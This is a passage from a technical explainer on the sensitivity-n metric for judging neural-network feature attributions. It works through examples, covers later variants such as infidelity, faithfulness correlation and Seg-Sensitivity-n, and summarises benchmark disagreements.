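Removing any feature destroys the product, so every removal costs 5 on top of the separate terms.

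| Features removed | Removal effects | Occlusion-1 sums | Integrated Gradients sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: x₁; x₂; x₃ | 6; 7; 8 | 6; 7; 8 | 2.67; 3.67; 4.67 |
| Two: x₁, x₂; x₁, x₃; x₂, x₃ | 8; 9; 10 | 13; 14; 15 | 6.33; 7.33; 8.33 |
| All three | 11 | 21 | 11 |

Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients both score a perfect 1 at n = 1 and n = 2. But Occlusion-1 overstates the effect of every pair by 5 and the total effect by 10, and Integrated Gradients gives the wrong effect for every set except the full one.

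The last row has no score because there is only one set of all N features, and a correlation cannot be computed from a single point. Completeness is therefore the only case the metric cannot test.

The score is also undefined when all sets of size n have the same removal effect, because the standard deviation in the denominator is then zero. This happens with the product x₁x₂x₃ from the previous section, where every removal lowers the output by exactly 1. It also happens when all the attributions are equal, even if they are correct. When the effects are nearly equal, the correlation is defined but depends on tiny differences between them.

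The metric also misses differences in scale between inputs, because it computes a separate correlation for each input and then averages them. A method could double its attributions on one image and halve them on the next without changing its score. A high average therefore does not show that an attribution of 0.3 means the same thing on two different inputs.

### The networks and the zero baseline

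Ancona and colleagues tested the five methods on twelve networks. Eight classified MNIST digits. These used two architectures, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain network of fully connected layers, and a convolutional network (CNN), each with four activation functions: ReLU, Tanh, Sigmoid and Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU). The other four networks classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), larger photographs (ImageNet) and film reviews (IMDB).

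| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP, two hidden layers of 512 units | 97.9% with ReLU, 98.1% with the other three |
| MNIST | CNN, two convolutional layers | 99.1% with ReLU, 98.8% with Tanh, 98.6% with Sigmoid, 98.8% with Softplus |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, four convolutional layers, ReLU | 80.5% |
| 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% |
| IMDB | MLP, one hidden layer of 250 units | 87.3% |
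| IMDB | LSTM, 64 units | 87.3% |

The IMDB networks used a vocabulary of the 5,000 most frequent words and took at most 500 words of each review as input. A word's attribution was the sum of the attributions to the components of its embedding, and a pixel's attribution in a colour image was the sum over its three channels.

The colour images ran from −1 to 1 like the MNIST digits, so their removed pixels also turned mid-grey. On this scale, removing a background pixel from an MNIST digit changes the input as much as removing a pixel of the pen stroke. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background would already equal the baseline, and all five methods would give it an attribution of zero. Integrated Gradients could not then have highlighted the empty middle of the handwritten zero, the example that motivated the new metric.

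*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates a related weakness by adding a constant to the inputs. This changes the heatmaps from Gradient * Input, because the method multiplies the gradient by the shifted input. For Integrated Gradients, the effect depends on the reference point and the kind of shift. Input scaling can likewise affect both quantities that the sensitivity-n metric correlates, the attributions and the change in output when features are removed, because it also determines what a removed feature looks like.

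Ancona and colleagues defend the zero baseline mainly on practical grounds. Zero was the usual choice in earlier work, and both Gradient * Input and LRP can be read as assuming it. An existing alternative averages the output over plausible values for the missing patch, given the surrounding image. They considered it extremely slow, taking up to hours for one image, and only marginally better. It also relies on neighbouring features being strongly correlated, which restricts it to images.

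Their other argument, that an all-zero input produces a near-zero output, supports using zero as the reference point for the total. But it provides little evidence about the partly intact, partly grey inputs on which the metric mostly relies. Later critics focused on these unnatural inputs.

### The results

The paper presents its scores as curves, and draws six conclusions from them.

Occlusion-1 showed the clearest pattern, with a correlation of 1 at n = 1 that fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues conclude that Occlusion-1 is better at identifying the few most important features, and that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP are preferable for effects that involve many features together. The decline is evidence of interactions between features, but the correlation of 1 at n = 1 is not evidence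 of quality, because there the test repeats the calculation that produced the attributions. Ancona and colleagues had already acknowledged this overlap for ranked removal in the workshop version.

In some cases, such as the MNIST MLP with Tanh, Gradient * Input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did. Rewriting Occlusion-1 as an integral explains how this can happen:

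$$d(\{i\})=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_i\to\alpha x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Occlusion-1 multiplies x_i by the average slope as feature i alone goes from zero to its actual value. Gradient * Input uses the slope at the actual value, so the two methods give nearly the same attribution if the slope barely changes along the way. Integrated Gradients also uses an average slope, but it changes all the features together.

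DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had very similar curves on most networks, so the paper recommends DeepLIFT as a faster approximation that needs one backward pass instead of many. The theory doesn't guarantee this similarity, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slope at each activation function along the path to the output, and a product of averages is not generally the average of the products. DeepLIFT did noticeably worse than Integrated Gradients on the IMDB LSTM, as its failure to satisfy completeness on products would suggest.

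ε-LRP matched Gradient * Input on the ReLU networks, as it had to, and failed with Sigmoid and Softplus, where the huge ratios near z = 0 concentrate the attribution on a few features. LRP can still work on LSTMs. Ancona and colleagues cite earlier work that adjusted the rule for multiplications and avoided the troublesome activation functions, but the adjusted method no longer fits their modified-gradient formula and needs its own implementation.

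The evidence for the conclusion about signs is weaker. Every method in the comparison produces signed attributions, and the correlation came close to 1 for at least some n. From this, Ancona and his coauthors infer that inputs can contain evidence against a class and that the methods can identify it correctly. But adding a large constant to every attribution would make them all positive without changing any score, so the correlation cannot confirm a sign. Ranked removal provides better support for the claim, because the output rose when features with negative attributions were removed. It also supports the paper's caveat that on Inception V3 the gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong, which made their heatmaps noisy. In the workshop tests, saliency maps did relatively better on that network because their attributions are unsigned and so avoid these errors.

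On the IMDB MLP, all five methods performed alike, with correlations at the maximum for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues interpret this as an example of Proposition 4 in practice, because the network is so shallow that it behaves almost linearly and each word's contribution doesn't depend on its context. The LSTM can use word order but was only as accurate as the MLP, which fits this interpretation.

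Still, the scores alone can't establish that a function is linear. For a sum of squares, x₁² + … + x_N², Gradient * Input returns twice the attributions of Occlusion-1, and the factor of two doesn't affect the correlation. Both methods would score 1 at every n below N as long as the squares are not all equal, even though the function is nonlinear in every feature. The workshop version was more careful. It noted that agreement between the methods does not in general imply a linear model, and said only that such agreement is unlikely with a nonlinear one.

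## How later researchers used, changed and criticised the metric

Most of the networks in the 2018 comparison were small. In *Restricting the Flow*, Karl Schulz, Leon Sixt and colleagues used the metric to test a new attribution method on two larger ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They kept the 2018 settings of 100 random sets for each n and 1,000 images. When they removed single pixels, all methods scored in the lowest 10% of the scale, and their scores differed little. When they removed random tiles of 8 × 8 pixels instead, the scores rose to about 30% of the scale.

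### From pixels to tiles

Yeh and colleagues had already suggested that such low scores can occur because removing scattered pixels leaves the pixels around them in place, so very little information is lost.

There is also a statistical reason. A thousand pixels scattered over a photograph include about the same share of every region, so one random set is much like another. Sixteen tiles cover about as many pixels, but they may hide a dog's face or miss the dog altogether. If attributions are constant within each tile, their sums vary eight times as much over random tiles as over the same number of scattered pixels. The correlation is then computed from much larger differences.

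With tiles, the metric counts only the total attribution in each tile, so coarse methods aren't penalised for spreading attribution evenly within a tile instead of placing it precisely. Occlusion with 8 × 8 patches scored perfectly for small n because its attributions are the effects of removing single tiles. Similarly, Occlusion-1 scores perfectly at n = 1 because its attributions are the effects of removing single features.

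Above 2,000 pixels, or about 31 tiles, the new Per-Sample Bottleneck was the best method on both networks. It adds noise to an internal layer and measures how many bits of information each position has to let through. In ResNet-50, that layer has 28 × 28 positions, one for each 8 × 8 tile of a 224 × 224 image, and this match in resolution may have helped the method. It also benefited because the metric ignores scale. Its attributions are in bits and are never negative, so there is no reason to expect their sums to equal changes in a class score, which the sensitivity-n property would require.

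Arne Gevaert and colleagues introduced Seg-Sensitivity-n in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. This variant replaces the square tiles with segments that follow the contents of the picture. To compare it with the original, they calculated each score 100 times on the same 256 images and measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean divided by the variance. Segments gave a much higher ratio on three datasets of large photographs and a smaller improvement on small images.

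Higher correlations alone would produce much of this gain. With 100 random sets, a true correlation of 0.05 gives a ratio of about 0.25, and one of 0.3 gives about 11. A steadier score is also not necessarily more accurate. The formula for Seg-Sensitivity-n uses the average attribution in a segment, not the total. If every pixel contributes 1 to the output, removing a three-pixel segment lowers the output by 3 and removing a one-pixel segment lowers it by 1, but both segments have an average attribution of 1. Correct attributions can therefore score below 1 even on an additive model.

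### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues changed the measure itself. Their infidelity, which they present as a generalisation of the 2018 metric, is

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(S(x)-S(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, and Φ contains one attribution per unit of each feature. The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the attributions predict. If I removes the features in a set T by setting them to zero, and R_i = x_iΦ_i, the formula becomes

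$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in T}R_i-d(T)\Big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared gap between the two sides of the sensitivity-n equation.

Yeh and colleagues wanted to allow changes other than setting features to one fixed value, such as moving them towards a noisy baseline. They replaced correlation with squared error because, they argued, correlation concerns only second-order moments (variances and covariances) and is harder to optimise. Squared error also detects mistakes that correlation misses. In the earlier example with the term 5x₁x₂x₃, Occlusion-1 overstated the effect of every pair by 5, which gives an infidelity of 25 on pairs but a correlation of 1.

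Finding the attributions with the lowest infidelity is a linear regression of the output changes on the perturbations, with no intercept. Sarpong and Commey describe the answer as a generalised least-squares solution:

$$\Phi^*=\big(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(S(x)-S(x-I))\big].$$

The solution is unique if the matrix can be inverted. By Proposition 4, no attributions can satisfy the equations for every n when features interact, but least squares finds the attributions that come closest on average for the removals the user cares about. Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods are optimal for particular perturbations. The table applies their results, and one further choice of perturbation, to the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where every removal lowers the output by 1.

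| Perturbation | Attributions with the lowest infidelity | For the product |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one random feature | Occlusion-1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remove all features | Any that satisfy completeness | Any three numbers that sum to 1 |
| Remove a random set, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Remove any of the seven non-empty sets, equally likely | The least-squares solution | ½, ½, ½ |

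The Shapley weights make the probability of removing a particular set of k features proportional to

$$\frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{k}\,k\,(N-k)} .$$

This weight is infinite when k = N, which in effect makes completeness a strict requirement. With equal weights, the best attributions have an infidelity of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 1 for Occlusion-1.

Users of infidelity still have to choose the perturbation, and their choice can determine which method scores best. In their main comparison, Yeh and colleagues removed random square patches, and the attributions optimised for square patches scored best, which they say they expected. On ImageNet, these attributions had an infidelity of 0.04, against 0.24 for Integrated Gradients. On MNIST, the figure was 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients.

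They also ran a small study with 16 people. Each participant saw a picture of a bird or frog beside a caption, together with an explanation, and guessed whether the classifier relied on the picture or the caption. Participants were right 88% of the time with the optimal explanation and 47% to 53% of the time with the other three. But the perturbation for the optimal explanation removed either the picture or the caption, the same two options participants had to choose between. The study is therefore better evidence for fitting the perturbation to the question than for infidelity in general.

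### Ancona's turn to Shapley values

Ancona himself moved towards one of these optimal solutions, Shapley values. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), Ancona, Öztireli and Gross argued for them because of the axioms they satisfy. One of these axioms is completeness, so Shapley values always satisfy sensitivity-N. They don't generally satisfy sensitivity-n for smaller n, as the product example shows.

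The paper's Proposition 2 states that only Shapley values satisfy five axioms together: completeness, zero attribution for features the function ignores, equal attribution for interchangeable features, linearity and continuity. This is true if attributions may depend only on the 2^N outputs from switching features on and off. Without that restriction, other methods also satisfy all five axioms. One such method calculates Shapley values for the move from the baseline to the point halfway to the input, calculates them again for the rest of the way, and adds the two. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), it gives ⅝ and ⅜, whereas the ordinary Shapley values are ½ and ½.

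Computing exact Shapley values for N features takes 2^N runs of the network. Ancona and his coauthors proposed an approximation, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), that takes about N². For a feature i and a number k, DASP treats all inputs in which k of the other features are present as a probability distribution, and passes its mean and variance through the layers instead of running the network on each input. The difference between the mean outputs with and without feature i estimates the feature's average contribution when k others are present. Averaging these estimates over all k gives an estimate of its Shapley value.

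Ancona and his colleagues judged DASP by how closely it matched the Shapley values, not by sensitivity-n. One test used a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to calculate the exact values with 262,144 runs of the network per patient. DASP came closer to these values than the other biased methods did, and sampling methods needed many more runs to overtake it. This shows that DASP approximates Shapley values well. Whether Shapley values are the right attributions depends on the axioms behind them.

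### Faithfulness correlation and Quantus

In 2020, Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura proposed a closely related metric called faithfulness correlation. It uses the same calculation, usually for one chosen set size, which gives a single point on the sensitivity-n curve. A single number is easier to report, but it does not show how a method's performance changes with n. On the three-feature function in the previous section, Occlusion-1 scored 1 for single features and −1 for pairs, so testing only one of these sizes would have led to opposite conclusions depending on which was chosen.

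*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness correlation over subsets of all sizes. This makes a high score much easier to get, because larger subsets have larger attribution sums and usually larger effects. For x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), giving every feature the same attribution produces a correlation of 0.93 over all eight subsets, even though these attributions don't show which feature matters most. At a fixed subset size, the correlation would be undefined.

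DeepFaith trains a network to produce explanations that score well on ten metrics, including faithfulness correlation and infidelity but not sensitivity-n. Guo and colleagues derive the training objective from a proof that one explanation can be optimal on all ten. The proof assumes that some attributions maximise the correlation for every collection of subsets, but interactions between features can make this impossible. On the same three-feature function, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.4x₃, R₃ must be larger than R₁ and R₂ for a perfect correlation on single features, but smaller than both for a perfect correlation on pairs. The proof therefore doesn't provide a general substitute for ground truth, though the trained network may still do well on the metrics.

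Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, includes sensitivity-n under its own name. Its default settings keep the Pearson correlation and the upper limit of 80% of the features, but other defaults can affect the results:

- Removed features become black instead of mid-grey, so many "removed" pixels in a dark picture barely change.
- The library divides attributions by their maximum, which doesn't affect the correlation as long as the maximum is positive.
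- The output is a probability unless the user asks for the logit.
- The number of removed features grows in steps of one. An image of 224 × 224 pixels would have 40,140 values of n, so a user has to choose larger steps for the calculation to be practical.

A reported "sensitivity-n score" is therefore hard to interpret without the settings.

### Unnatural inputs

The most common objection to all these measures is that a photograph with grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data. The network's output on it may be arbitrary, and a fall in the score may reflect the strange input more than the missing features.

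Sensitivity-n is partly protected against the effect of images looking unnatural once pixels are removed. If this effect lowers the output by 3 whichever n pixels are removed, the correlation stays the same, because the extra drop is equal for every random set of that size. The protection fails when the extra drop depends on which pixels are missing, for example when a removed tile creates a false edge across an object.

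Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, ROAR, which retrains the network on the altered images. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image, or even the shape of the removed area. ROAR then measures which features are informative in the data rather than which ones the original network used. This objection is strong when the goal is to explain a particular network.

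Researchers can also try several kinds of replacement, as Gevaert and colleagues did when they compared the average colour, blurring and random noise in their ranked-removal metrics. On ImageNet, correlations between scores from different replacements ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, so the choice mattered more for some metrics than for others.

In language models, the method of removing tokens can greatly change how well an explanation scores. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. They counted how often the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than randomly chosen ones. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations beat random choice 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with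 replacement text. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%.

The Llama result is an extreme case, since the median gap over 21 comparisons on short texts was 1.7 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both kinds of removal and treating disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. Their test uses rankings, but the advice also suits sensitivity-n, which depends just as much on how features are removed.

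### Cost and sampling noise

Random sets make the scores noisy, and reducing the noise takes more model evaluations. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured this for infidelity on images of skin lesions. They used 640 evaluations to get reliable estimates, which took 4,925 seconds on average. Their own metric, which involves no randomness, needed 40 evaluations and took 594 seconds.

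It gets this speed by returning to ranked removal, following the order of the attributions and checking whether the output moves in the direction each sign predicts. It can therefore assess local attributions such as gradients, which scored little better than random under ordinary ranked removal, even on linear models. However, it doesn't test whether the sizes of the attributions add up.

Averaging sensitivity-n over many images makes the noise small when comparing methods, but it doesn't make the result for a single image more reliable. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 benchmark of vision transformers and convolutional networks, has the same difficulty with faithfulness correlation, which it identifies as the noisiest of its metrics from image to image. The paper limits its conclusion to the set size and number of runs it used.

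That benchmark also takes the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it, so that it can compare methods that produce signed attributions with methods that don't. This penalises correct signs. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the correct attributions of 3, −2 and 1 have a correlation of 1 with the effects of removing single features, but their absolute values have a correlation of only 0.40.

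### Disagreement between metrics

Metrics that measured the same quality would rank attribution methods in roughly the same order, as some metrics do on an additive model. Iselborn and colleagues prove that, if the rankings are consistent, attributions that satisfy sensitivity-n for every n also get the best possible score in ranked removal. When features interact, the metrics can rank methods differently even if each works as intended, because they measure the effects of different removals.

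Using 256 images from each of eight image datasets, Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most of their metrics, including sensitivity-n and infidelity. The results also varied by dataset. DeepSHAP, a slower method derived from DeepLIFT, scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT scored better on most MNIST images by almost all metrics.

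The baseline may explain some of this reversal. Ancona and colleagues note that DeepSHAP with a fixed zero baseline is the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, so the two differ mainly when DeepSHAP averages over several baselines. A ranking from one dataset is weak evidence of the ranking on another. Gevaert and colleagues advise users to run a small pilot on their own data, keep metrics that rank methods consistently from image to image, and drop those that duplicate one another.

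*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a larger benchmark from 2024 by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, found similar disagreement without using sensitivity-n. It used 20 metrics, including faithfulness correlation and infidelity, to compare 17 methods. It also tested whether each method's ranks from different faithfulness metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they did in 44% of the tests on average. The ranks always passed this test for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients with many baselines, and never for occlusion. A study that reports only one of these metrics can therefore reach a conclusion that would not hold under another.

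### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use sensitivity-n itself. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new method, Reveal-IG, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. Each pixel's attribution is the sum of the signed attributions for its colour channels, and the model output is the logit. The study also repeats its image tests on a vision transformer to check whether the results hold beyond convolutional networks.

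It includes the metric for much the same reason as the original. The accompanying insertion and deletion tests use the signs only to select pixels that support the class, while sensitivity-n treats the whole map as dividing the output into positive and negative parts. As before, though, the correlation does not show whether individual signs are correct.

Other recent studies use related metrics but not sensitivity-n itself. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) evaluated a replacement for gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, using six metrics from Quantus, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation. The mean infidelity of PullbackAscent, one of the paper's methods, was 2.8 to 5.5 times lower than that of its gradient-based counterpart.

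*NObSP* (2026) uses faithfulness correlation for tabular data. For class activation maps, which highlight broad regions of an image, it instead removes whole regions, on the grounds that changing single pixels doesn't match the maps' coarse detail. Schulz and colleagues had made the same kind of adjustment with their tiles six years earlier.
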